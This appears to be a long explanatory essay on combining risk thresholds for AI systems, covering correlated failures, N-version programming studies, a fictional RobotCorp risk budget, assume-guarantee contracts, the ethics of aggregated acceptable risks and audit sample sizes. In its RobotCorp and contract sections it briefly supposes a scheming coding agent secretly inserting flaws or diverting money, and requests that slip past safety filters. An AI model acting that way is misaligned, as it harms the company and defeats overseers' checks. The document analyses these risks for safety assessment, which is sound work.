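MIT's *Useful Facts and Definitions* (2026), a handout for a computer security course, stresses that the union bound applies whether or not the events are independent. This is the main reason engineers can set limits for parts without studying every interaction between them. But the limits for the parts have to be tighter than the limit for the whole. To ensure that a two-part system fails at most once in 10,000 requests, a team could limit each part to 1 failure in 20,000 requests.

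### Why nines add for backups only

If two independent backups have k₁ and k₂ nines, both fail with probability

10^(−k₁) × 10^(−k₂) = 10^(−(k₁ + k₂))

so their nines add. Two independent filters with four nines each make a pair with eight. For parts in series, engineers add the probabilities instead, which reduces the number of nines. Two parts with four nines each give a failure probability of up to 2 in 10,000, or 3.7 nines.

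| Two parts with four nines each | Both parts needed | Either part enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail on the same requests | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Failures are independent | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| They never fail on the same request | 3.7 | no limit |

If a system fails whenever any of its n equally reliable parts fails, it can have log₁₀ n fewer nines of reliability than each part. For example, ten parts with four nines each (99.99%) may leave the system with three (99.9%). The loss is the same when a single part must handle n requests without failing.

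The least reliable component in a series contributes most to the system's failure probability. If the dose lookup has four nines and the translator has six, their combined failure probability is about 1.01 in 10,000. A perfect translator would reduce that only to 1 in 10,000, while raising the lookup to five nines would reduce it to 0.11 in 10,000.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that when developers combine several safety techniques, the remaining risk depends heavily on whether the techniques fail independently. Suppose there are ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, and any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 1 in 10 if they always fail together.

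Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI with what people want, checking them for seven general ways such techniques might fail. One is a sudden jump in the AI's capabilities, and another is that developers may be unwilling to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as weaker performance. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strongly the failures are correlated.

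Even a small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a jump in capabilities that defeats all ten techniques, the chance of disaster is at least 1 in 1,000, and an eleventh technique with the same weakness wouldn't lower that minimum. Similarly, if 1% of each filter's failures have a cause that defeats both, the two filters together fail about once in a million requests instead of once in 100 million.

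A poor backup whose weaknesses differ from the main safeguard's can be more useful than a good one with the same weaknesses. A second filter that is 99.99% reliable adds nothing if it misses the same 100 answers as the existing filter, while an independent filter that is only 99% reliable would let through one of them on average. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with a higher failure rate if it fails in different circumstances.

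### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Common-cause failure means that several parts fail for the same reason. One way to avoid it in software might be to have people write several versions of a program separately, then use the answer most versions give. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

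In this 1980s experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases.

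Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The published statistics imply that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

A program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of those and 613 others, so the California program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. If the two had failed independently, we would expect them to fail together on 0.3 tests.

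Several students made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, more than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after other researchers found ambiguities in an earlier version. The experiment covered only one small problem, and they cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, but not that they are useless.

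Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents built on 23 models. They gave each agent the same specification, asked for versions in three programming languages, and accepted 48 programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using another company's model or another language did not remove the shared mistakes. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

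Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. However, much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program with 10,469 failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173. At least one group in 20 failed on 419 tests, whereas three independent programs that each failed that often would lose the vote only about once in two million tests. Voting does not remove mistakes that most of a group share.

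*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains why hardware methods can mislead when used for combining component thresholds. Hardware components often fail at random, for example because of radiation, so engineers can measure how often they fail. If one valve wears out, a second may well keep working. Software failures are systematic, meaning the cause is in the design and remains until someone changes it, so a second copy of a faulty filter will miss the same answers as the first.

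Aviation regulators require evidence that failures are independent. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and calls for specific studies of it. Engineers look for equipment so close together that one failure could damage its neighbours, outside events such as fires or bird strikes, and shared errors in specification, design or maintenance. For the assistant's two filters, the equivalents might be a shared server, an attack that gets past both, and similar training data.

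Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability, and they think the subjective arguments for that assumption are too weak. An auditor who knows only that each filter catches 99.99% of harmful answers should therefore credit the pair with only 99.99%. To justify a higher figure, the auditor can run both filters on the same harmful answers and count how many get past both, which doesn't require assuming independence.

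### Dividing a limit among the parts

A risk budget is a total permitted probability of harm that a team divides among parts, hazards or actors. Because of the union bound, the whole system meets the total limit if:

1. the shares add up to no more than the total;
2. each part meets its share;
3. every harmful event belongs to at least one part;
4. all the shares use the same exposure and the same definition of harm.

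A system threshold can be divided among the system's parts without showing that the parts are independent. British regulators did this for Concorde when they divided a threshold of 1 in 10 million per flight hour among 100 failure conditions.

Calculating the risk for a system with backups takes an extra step. In an FAA example, any of seven combinations of failures would cause the same accident. Engineers first multiply the probabilities of the failures within each combination, because all of them must happen to cause the accident, and then add the seven results. The total is about 2.2 in a billion for a flight of two and a half hours, or 0.9 in a billion per hour, which is within the FAA's limit.

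The design in this example still fails two other FAA rules. One of them limits how much designers can rely on a backup that may already be broken. Such a hidden failure can last for many flights before anyone notices, and in some combinations a single further fault would then cause the accident. In those cases, the FAA allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is present, but one such failure in the example has a chance of 4 in 1,000.

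### The RobotCorp budget

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, that wants to use an AI coding agent. In its draft safety case, RobotCorp claims that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. It splits this limit equally between harm with and without human malice, giving each 1 in 20,000. It then splits the share without malice equally between mistakes and scheming, giving each 1 in 40,000.

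A scheming agent could cause harm by writing dangerous code for the robots or by acting on the company's own systems, for example by diverting money.

| Branch | Share of the budget | In units of 1 in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | 2 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | 1 |
| Scheming, through the robots' code | 1 in 40,000 | 1 |
| Scheming, through other systems | none yet | ? |
| **Total limit** | **1 in 10,000** | **4** |

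The limit on harm through the robots' code uses the whole share of the risk budget for scheming. For harm through other systems, the case requires only an "acceptable residual risk", with allocations that "aren't set yet". The three branches with numbers already use the entire budget of 1 in 10,000, so the total can stay within it only if this fourth branch has no risk. RobotCorp could fix this by limiting harm through the robots' code to 1 in 50,000 and harm through other systems to 1 in 200,000, which add up to 1 in 40,000.

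The case also assumes that every harmful scenario falls in exactly one branch. A scenario with several causes goes to the branch of the dominant cause. The union bound doesn't require this, because counting a scenario in two branches only overstates the total. The greater danger is omitting a scenario. If an employee asks the agent to hide a small flaw and the agent secretly adds a larger one, the team studying malice and the team studying scheming could each leave the scenario to the other. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the dominant-cause rule on mixed cases.

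Three-quarters of the budget also depends on work outside this safety case, which leaves malice and mistakes to separate ones. The researchers list the lack of any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target as another open problem. These gaps are understandable in a draft that they wrote to try out a method, and they used it to consider whether to fund further work, not whether to deploy the agent. The numbers at least make the missing share easy to find. If the case had rated every branch "low", nobody could have checked whether the branches added up. (Whether several acceptable risks make an acceptable total is a separate, ethical question.)

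### Confidence has a budget too

An auditor usually has only an estimate of each part's failure probability, and the estimate may be wrong. Suppose the auditor tests ten parts and gives a 95% upper bound for each. Each bound is too low in up to 5% of audits. By the union bound, at least one of the ten is too low in up to 50% of audits, so the guaranteed confidence that all ten are correct is only

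1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

| How the auditor's errors are related | Confidence that all ten bounds are correct |
|---|---|
| Unknown | at least 50% |
| Independent | about 60% |
| All ten bounds are too low in the same audits | 95% |

If an auditor has a bound of 1 in 100,000 for each of ten parts, each with 95% confidence, the bounds add up to a system bound of 1 in 10,000. Without further assumptions, the auditor can guarantee only 50% confidence in that system bound. To guarantee 95%, the auditor could use a confidence level of 99.5% for each part, which requires more testing.

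The guarantee is often pessimistic, because if the bound for one part is slightly too low, the total may still be correct when the bounds for other parts are higher than they need to be. An auditor who can test the whole system can avoid this problem by calculating a single bound for it.

The written argument in a safety case raises a similar problem, although confidence there means how strongly someone believes a claim, not how often a test procedure is right. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building such arguments, proposes multiplying together the confidence in each claim that rests directly on evidence. A more cautious option is to apply the union bound again, adding up the doubt in each claim, where doubt is 1 minus confidence.

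If each of 25 claims has 95% confidence, multiplying the confidences gives about 28% confidence that all of them are true. The more cautious method is to add up the doubts, but these total 125%, so it guarantees no minimum confidence. *Assurance 2.0* suggests that if people rate confidence in words, 15 to 25 ratings of "high" might combine to give only "medium".

Many safety engineers distrust such calculations. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that a single number could reliably express qualitative evidence. This is a good reason not to take a result such as 28% literally. But the arithmetic shows that a long argument needs very strong support at every step, which people can easily miss when they read one claim at a time.

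### Promises that depend on the inputs

A part's failure probability usually depends on its inputs. In an assume-guarantee contract, the team responsible for a part promises a bound on that probability, provided that the inputs meet a stated condition. Teams can chain these contracts if each promise ensures that the next team's condition is met.

The example below is a chain of one filter and the assistant, with average counts per million user requests. For simplicity, we assume that only dangerous requests can lead to harm.

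- **Filter.** If at most 10,000 requests are dangerous, at most 100 dangerous requests get past the filter.
- **Assistant.** If at most 100 dangerous requests get past the filter, at most 10 end in serious harm.
- **Conclusion.** If at most 10,000 requests are dangerous, at most 10 end in serious harm.

The conclusion follows from the two contracts by logic alone and is well within R2's limit of 100. But testers checked the contracts on particular inputs, and those inputs may change.

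| Situation | Dangerous requests | Get past the filter | End in serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| More attackers | 200,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| New wording that fools the filter half the time | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Requests that fool the filter often fool the assistant too | 10,000 | 100 | 50 |

When more attackers arrive, the filter still blocks 99% of dangerous requests and the assistant still refuses 90% of the rest. The increase makes the condition in the filter team's contract false, which makes the assistant team's condition false too. Neither team has broken its contract, but the company has twice as many harmful requests as R2 allows.

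With the new wording, the number of dangerous requests stays within the filter team's condition, but the promise is false. The condition should have covered the type of dangerous requests as well as their number.

The last row is easy to overlook because the filter, not the users, changes which requests the assistant receives. A 90% refusal rate measured on ordinary dangerous requests does not show how often the assistant will refuse in use, when the dangerous requests it receives are mainly those deceptive enough to get past the filter. This is another form of common-cause failure. The assistant team needs to test with requests that have already passed the filter.

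A chain can also be circular. Suppose the assistant team promises few harmful answers if a monitor catches repeat attackers, and the monitoring team promises to catch them if the assistant gives few harmful answers. Both contracts can hold while the assistant gives many harmful answers and the monitor misses repeat attackers, because neither condition is met. At least one team has to support its promise without relying on the other's.

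Even a sound contract is only as reliable as its condition:

P(harm) ≤ P(condition is false) + P(harm when the condition is true)

If the condition fails for 1 request in 1,000, the bound on harm is no lower than 1 in 1,000, even if the parts are 99.999999% reliable whenever the condition holds.

Customers of AI developers already face this problem. The RobotCorp researchers considered reusing the safety case that Google DeepMind made for its model, but that case relied on oversight inside Google, which customers don't get when they buy the model. It also covered only severe harm, which the researchers took to mean more than $1 billion in losses, while RobotCorp wanted to prevent losses above $10 million. They recommend that AI developers give customers a list of the assumptions of use and of what each customer must do for the safety claim to hold. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars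 and railways already do this.

Khlaaf proposes borrowing the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving vehicles. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. A driverless taxi, for example, might be limited to certain roads and weather. Such a description could supply the condition in a contract. Writing one for a general-purpose assistant is much harder, since people can ask it almost anything. Khlaaf argues that without one, a system has too many possible uses, and therefore too many risks, for anyone to evaluate its safety.

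Someone also has to check that the condition remains true. RobotCorp's draft does this for changes to the agent itself. After any change to the model version, the surrounding software or the agent's permissions, the agent can only propose code until it passes the evaluation again. Users' behaviour can change without any such event to trigger a new check. The company in the example could monitor how many requests the filter blocks. This would reveal a rise in ordinary attacks but not new wording that gets past the filter, so reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the requests that got through.

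## When acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one

RobotCorp started with a total limit and divided it. Regulators and companies more often judge each choice against a limit of its own, and nobody limits the total. Suppose the law lets a developer run up to a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and ten developers each run exactly that chance. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

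1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or 9.6%. Every developer has obeyed the law, but people who would accept a 1% risk might well refuse one of 9.6%. The arithmetic is right, so the trouble must lie in the idea of an acceptable risk.

### Three premises that can't all be true

The puzzle needs only three premises, where t is the highest acceptable risk:

1. A choice is acceptable if its risk is at most t, and unacceptable if its risk is higher.
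2. If each of two choices is acceptable whether or not the other goes ahead, it is acceptable to make both.
3. Some pairs of choices have a risk of at most t each, but more than t together.

In any pair that premise 3 describes, each choice is acceptable by premise 1, so making both is acceptable by premise 2. But the joint risk is more than t, so making both is also unacceptable by premise 1.

Premise 3 is the hardest to deny. Two independent risks of t have a combined risk of t + t(1 − t), which is more than t unless t is 0 or 1. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why neither exception helps. Nearly any action has some chance of causing nearly any harm, so a limit of 0 forbids almost everything, while a limit of 1 forbids almost nothing because harm is hardly ever certain.

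The words "whether or not" in premise 2 exclude choices that interfere with each other. In Huemer's example, a bomb-disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off. This isn't a counterexample to premise 2, because cutting the red wire is acceptable only if the officer doesn't cut the blue one. The ten developers' choices don't interfere in this way, because none of them makes another's model more dangerous.

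Premise 1 looks arbitrary. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be entirely permissible and a 28% chance strictly forbidden. Tarsney then derives a limit from a principle. Suppose you have a ticket for a big game, but you may have promised to help a friend paint her house that day. From best to worst, the possible outcomes are:

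1. You promised, and you paint.
2. You did not promise, and you see the game.
3. You did not promise, and you paint anyway.
4. You promised, and you see the game.

Let p be the probability that you promised. Your chance of doing at least as well as outcome 2 is p if you paint and 1 − p if you go to the game. At every other level, painting is at least as likely as the game to do at least that well. So if p is 0.5 or more, painting is at least as good a bet at every level, and there is no reason to prefer the game. This gives a non-arbitrary limit of 0.5, but that is much too lax for a safety requirement. Tarsney concedes that a judge who accepted a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person would seem far too careless, and offers the limit only as the least caution that reason requires. Any stricter limit probably involves some convention, but the contradiction arises for any limit between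 0 and 1.

### The same problem for belief

The lottery paradox, a puzzle about belief that Henry Kyburg published in 1961, has the same structure. *A Review of the Lottery Paradox* gives a version with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. If it is rational to accept any statement with a probability above 0.99, then it is rational to accept that ticket 1 will lose, since the probability of that is 0.999. The same is true of every other ticket. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, although we know that one will.

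Douven describes three conflicting principles in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*. The Lockean Thesis is that it is rational to believe anything that is probable enough, which parallels premise 1, that a low enough risk is acceptable. The Conjunction Principle is that if it is rational to believe each of two things, it is rational to believe both together, which parallels premise 2. The third principle is that it is not rational to believe a contradiction.

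David Makinson found a related puzzle in 1964, as a graduate student reading a mathematics textbook. The author had presumably believed every statement in the book, but wrote in the preface that errors must remain. This was sensible, even though the statements and the preface can't all be true. A developer could reasonably include the same warning in a long risk report.

Kyburg gave up the Conjunction Principle. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, keeps it as a "lossy" rule, meaning that each use can lower the probability of the conclusion. The doubts about the individual claims at worst add up, as they do in a long safety case, so it is reasonable to combine a few claims that are well above the required probability, but not a thousand that barely reach it.

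Makinson contrasts this with adding a condition, which can reduce a high probability to zero in one step. For example, an assistant's answers may be harmless 99.99% of the time overall, but never harmless when a request contains a certain trick phrase.

The comparison with belief has a limit. A person who believes that each ticket will lose can decline to combine those beliefs, but everyone is exposed to the risks from all ten developers at once, so someone has to judge the total risk.

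### Two skiers and a million trials

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) brought the problem into ethics, in an argument against the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good they would do. In their case, as Tarsney retells it, two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. You believe that you should shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose but must never shoot one who doesn't know about the danger, and you can't be sure which kind either skier is.

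Suppose you may shoot a skier if the chance that he is innocent is at most 5%, and for each of two skiers it is 4%. Then you may shoot each of them, considered separately. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so it seems that you may not shoot both. Jackson and Smith add that you might be a good enough shot to kill both with one bullet. It would be strange if you were allowed to kill both skiers only by using separate bullets.

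Huemer applies the argument to criminal courts. Suppose it is always wrong to punish an innocent person knowingly, and a court may convict only if the chance of innocence is at most 1 in 100,000, which is far stricter than any real court's standard. If a million convictions each carried that risk, we would expect ten innocent people to go to prison, and the chance of at least one would be above 99.99%. If we applied the limit to all the convictions together, we would have to close the courts.

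These arguments are aimed at prohibitions that no benefit can outweigh. A safety limit is one of these if a developer may not exceed it however useful its model is. A limit that only triggers a closer review is less vulnerable to the arguments, because the reviewers can consider the total risk and the benefits.

### What could give way

One proposed solution is to judge whole plans instead of single acts. Under this approach, you may shoot either skier, but once you have shot one, you may not shoot the other. Huemer objects that this makes the standard for one case depend on irrelevant events elsewhere. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next trial, while a new jury would need only 95%. If other people's acts count too, every conviction anywhere raises the standard for the next defendant.

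This objection is strong for trials, where defendants are entitled to equal treatment, but weaker for developers. If a lake can supply one angler but not a thousand, it isn't absurd to turn the thousandth away. That is unfair to latecomers, but a regulator can avoid the unfairness by dividing the total allowed risk in advance, which would give each of the ten developers about 0.1%.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the limit by asking what each person is entitled to object to. The first skier can object to a high risk of being killed while innocent, but can't add the second skier's risk to their own. Neither skier's risk of being killed while innocent exceeds 5%, so on this view you may shoot both.

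Huemer objects to views of this kind with an example. Suppose the limit is a 10% risk to any one innocent person, and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. One is to shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. The other is to let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%, so the limit permits destroying a city but not shooting the man.

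A limit per person therefore needs a limit on the total as well, and Britain's nuclear regulator has both. AI raises another difficulty, because the reply works best when the risks fall on different people, as they do when an assistant gives bad advice to one user at a time. If each developer's disaster would kill everyone in the country, the same people face all ten risks, and each of them can object to the full 9.6%. Huemer notes that the contradiction returns when several acts endanger the same person. He says such cases are rarer, but they are the normal case for AI catastrophes.

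A third possibility is that the standard for "acceptable" changes with the context, as it does for "low". A 1% risk is acceptable when a regulator considers one developer, but the standard for each developer falls to 0.1% when it considers an industry of ten. Premises 1 and 2 can then each be true in some context, but the argument needs both to be true in the same one. This reading explains why both premises sound plausible, and it causes few problems in conversation. It works less well in law, because one office would accept a developer at 0.5% and another would reject it. The regulator would also have to forecast how many developers there will be.

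Huemer prefers to drop the limit and weigh each risk by its probability. If a certain disaster counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of disaster counts with weight p × W, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Expected harms add up, so two projects that are each worth their risk, whether or not the other goes ahead, are together worth their combined risk. The ten developers might still fail this test as a group if their assistants do much the same job, because the tenth would add as much risk as the first but far less benefit.

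This is the most coherent of the answers, but someone has to set W, and people often adopt a limit because they can't agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. For a regulator that keeps a limit, giving up premise 2 seems the easiest option. A licence would then certify that one developer's risk is acceptable on its own. It would imply nothing about the combined risk of ten licences, so the regulator would need a separate limit for the total.

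### What counts as one choice?

Until a regulator sets that second limit, the verdict depends on what the first one applies to.

| What the 1% limit applies to | Risk of at least one disaster | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One developer for one year | 1% | yes |
| Ten developers for one year | 9.6% | no |
| One developer for ten years | 9.6% | no |
| Ten developers for ten years | 63% | no |

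Even with a fixed limit, a company can get a risky release past its reviewers by splitting it. Suppose ten new features together carry a 5% risk of disaster, which is over a limit of 1% per release. If the company releases them one at a time, and their risks are equal and independent, each carries about 0.5% and passes. Conversely, if two of the ten developers merged, the new company would have a 2% risk and break the law, even though their models hadn't changed.

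Rules about safeguards have the same weakness. If a company must adopt any safeguard that lowers its yearly risk by at least 1 percentage point, it can refuse two safeguards that lower the risk by 0.9 points each, but would have to adopt them if they were combined into a single package. Huemer describes a similar case, in which a donor should not support either of two struggling artists but should support both.

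Tarsney suggests counting choices by what a person can control separately. Someone who can shoot either skier alone faces two choices, even if one bullet would carry out both. Each choice then has to meet the limit, but their combined risk does not. Tarsney admits that if you could only shoot both skiers or neither, you would face a single choice with a 7.8% risk and have to let twenty people die. A company could likewise make a forbidden release permissible by adding a separate switch for each feature.

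Tarsney also has a sorites argument against drawing the line anywhere. It starts with one person who runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others, which seems permissible. The later steps change one detail at a time:

- A thousand people each do this, in different places.
- One person does it a thousand times over a lifetime.
- That person does it a thousand times at once.
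- One button carries out all thousand choices.
- The button is the only option, so there is a single choice.
- The risks are linked, so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
- The person knows the names of the ten.

Each step looks too small to matter, but the series ends with someone knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000. Tarsney isn't comfortable with any of the places where an absolutist could resist, but thinks they should resist at the single choice. A safety rule therefore has to specify its unit. A group of people and a period, such as everyone in Britain for one year, is a better unit than a release or a company, because a developer can't divide it.

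### Safe in every respect

A system can also meet several separate limits, such as those on bad advice, help with crime and leaks of private data. Whether that makes it "safe" depends on how the word combines its dimensions. *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives* (Sassoon, 2013) contrasts "healthy" with "long". "Healthy" can cover blood pressure, infections and much else at once, while "long" can describe length in space or in time but never both together.

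Sassoon, in *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy*, proposes that a person is healthy if healthy in every respect, and sick if not healthy in at least one. Applied to safety, this gives:

x is safe: for every respect Q, x is safe in Q

x is dangerous: for some respect Q, x is not safe in Q

The evidence comes from phrases with "except". "Everyone is happy except Dan" sounds natural and "someone is happy except Dan" does not, because only a general claim can have exceptions. So if "safe" means safe in every respect, "safe except for" should sound natural. If "dangerous" means dangerous in some respect, then "not dangerous" means dangerous in no respect, and "not dangerous, except for" should sound natural too. Sassoon asked English speakers to rate such phrases from 1 to 7.

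| Phrase | healthy | safe | sick | dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "..., except for" | 5.57 | 3.79 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| "not ..., except for" | 2.51 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 3.28 |

Sassoon's results for "safe" and "dangerous" lean in the predicted directions, even after adjusting for how natural each adjective sounds without an exception. But "safe, except for" scored below the scale's midpoint, so the evidence is weaker than for "healthy".

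A second study described two patients. Dan had ideal results on two medical tests but was outside the normal range on a third. Sam was only just within the normal range on all three. Among participants who had to explain their answers, 94% called Sam healthy and 64% said Dan was not healthy. The other 36% apparently took "healthy" to mean healthy in most respects. When participants did not have to explain, and the tests were for lasting conditions such as high cholesterol, only 33% said Dan was not healthy.

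A developer who calls a model "safe" after it passes nine tests out of ten will therefore mislead some readers. The two definitions also leave out anything that is neither safe nor dangerous, such as Rotstein and Winter's bumpy road. Sassoon replies that plain negation leaves such gaps too, since people may hesitate to call someone either "healthy" or "not healthy". A requirement can avoid the dispute by listing the respects in which safety is judged and how many of them the system must pass.

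### Three systems, each safer than the next

It is harder to say what makes one system safer than another. Suppose auditors measure three assistants on three kinds of harm, each with a limit of 50 cases per million requests.

| Assistant | Bad advice | Help with crime | Data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 45 | 35 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 5 |

The natural rule that one assistant is safer than another if it does better on most criteria can rank assistants in a circle. For example, with three criteria, A could beat B on advice and leaks, B could beat C on advice and crime, and C could beat A on crime and leaks. The rule would then rate A safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. A company could replace A with C, C with B and B with A, announce a safer assistant each time, and end up with A again.

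D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, connect such cases with the theory of voting by treating each dimension of a word as a voter. The central result is Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, concerns procedures for turning many people's preferences into one collective ordering. In terms of safety, we might want a rule that uses only the order of the systems on each criterion and meets five conditions:

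- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- It ranks all the systems from safest to least safe, allowing ties but no cycles.
- A system that is safer on every criterion is safer overall.
- The order of two systems depends only on how those two perform.
- No single criterion always decides.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three systems. The majority rule fails the second condition. So does a rule that calls one system at least as safe as another only if it is at least as safe on every criterion, because it can't rank A, B and C at all. A rule that puts deaths first, and uses other criteria only to break ties, fails the last condition. It would also let the smallest difference in fatal risk outweigh any number of injuries.

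For many words, D'Ambrosio and Hedden find the most natural solution is to use the sizes of the differences as well as their order. If the auditors can compare units across criteria, they can weight each criterion and add up the results.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Veto: at most 50 on every criterion | only B passes |
| Pass count: at most 50 on at least two criteria | all three pass |
| Sum with equal weights | A 110, C 125, B 130: A is safest |
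| Sum with crime counted five times | B 270, C 325, A 350: B is safest |
| Sum with leaks counted five times | C 145, A 270, B 330: C is safest |
| Product of the three rates | C 17,500, A 24,000, B 78,750: C is safest |

The measurements are the same in every row. A veto is easy to check and prevents a good score on leaks from hiding a bad one on crime. But B passes the veto despite having the most harmful cases in total, so limits on each criterion don't replace a limit on the total. Pass counts are a worse measure of "safer" because they ignore how far each result is from the cutoff. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that two things can pass on the same dimensions even though one is better on all of them. For example, an assistant with 1 case of each kind would tie with one that had 49 of each.

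Pass counts and majorities also depend on how someone divides the criteria. If the auditors split data leaks into names, addresses and medical records, and C beats A and A beats B on all three, leaks make up three of the five criteria. By majority, C is then safer than A and A is safer than B, so the cycle disappears. The company that chooses the list of criteria can choose the winner, much as it could by splitting a release.

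The product rule needs no common unit because it depends only on percentage changes, so halving leaks counts as much as halving help with crime. A company that added up an assistant's nines on each criterion would be using this rule, perhaps without realizing it. The rule's weakness is that an assistant that never leaked would have a product of zero and rank first, however often it helped criminals.

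D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that comparisons like "safer" are often vague, because many sets of weights are reasonable and the facts don't determine which to use. R3 is therefore less definite than it looked. Unlike R1, it needs no standard for "low", but when there are several kinds of harm, it needs a rule for combining them. The company can at least report which weights make its claim true. If advice and leaks count equally, A is the safest of the three as long as help with crime counts less than 1.8 times as much as either. A reader who thinks help with crime should count three times as much can then choose B.

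Weights also require suitable measurements. Hedden and Nebel (2024) note that there is no reason to expect every dimension of a concept to have the same type of scale. An auditor can count leaks but may have only a rating such as "low" for the risk of sabotage, and that rating can't go into a weighted sum.

For R3, the company could instead require that the new assistant be no worse than the old one on any criterion. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reject this rule as an account of words like "healthier" because it leaves too many pairs unranked. That is less of a problem when deciding whether to replace an assistant, since the company can keep the old one whenever the rule doesn't rank the two. The rule needs no weights and can't produce a cycle, but it would block a new assistant that prevented a hundred crimes but caused one more leak.

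## What testing can show about a threshold

In the comparison of assistants A, B and C, as in a model check, each system's failure rate was given. For a real assistant, auditors have to find this rate by testing. Whether they can confirm or refute R2 or R3 depends on how many requests they check and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### How many clean trials R2 needs

Suppose an auditor checks n requests and finds no serious harm. If each request has a probability p of ending in serious harm, and the requests are independent, the chance of a clean run like this is

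(1 − p)ⁿ

A risky assistant can have a clean run by luck, so the auditor has to make n large enough for this to be rare. For 95% confidence, an assistant at R2's limit of 1 in 10,000 may have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,955.8

It therefore takes 29,956 clean trials to support R2. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on p after n clean trials at about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p.

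If an auditor needs ten minutes to trace what happened after each request, 29,956 trials would take about 5,000 hours a month. Many good assistants would still fail the audit. An assistant with a risk of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of what R2 allows, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in the sample and a less than 3% chance of passing all twelve monthly audits in a year.

The auditor can be fairer to good assistants by allowing some failures, but then needs more trials to keep the same confidence.

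| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true risk is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | about 169,600 | 77% | almost 100% |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting. If the auditor plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 47,400 trials, an assistant at the limit gets two chances to pass. This raises its total chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more.

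### Results that settle nothing

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934, gives bounds for any number of failures. After x failures in n trials:

- The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have a 5% chance.
- The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which x or more failures would have a 5% chance.

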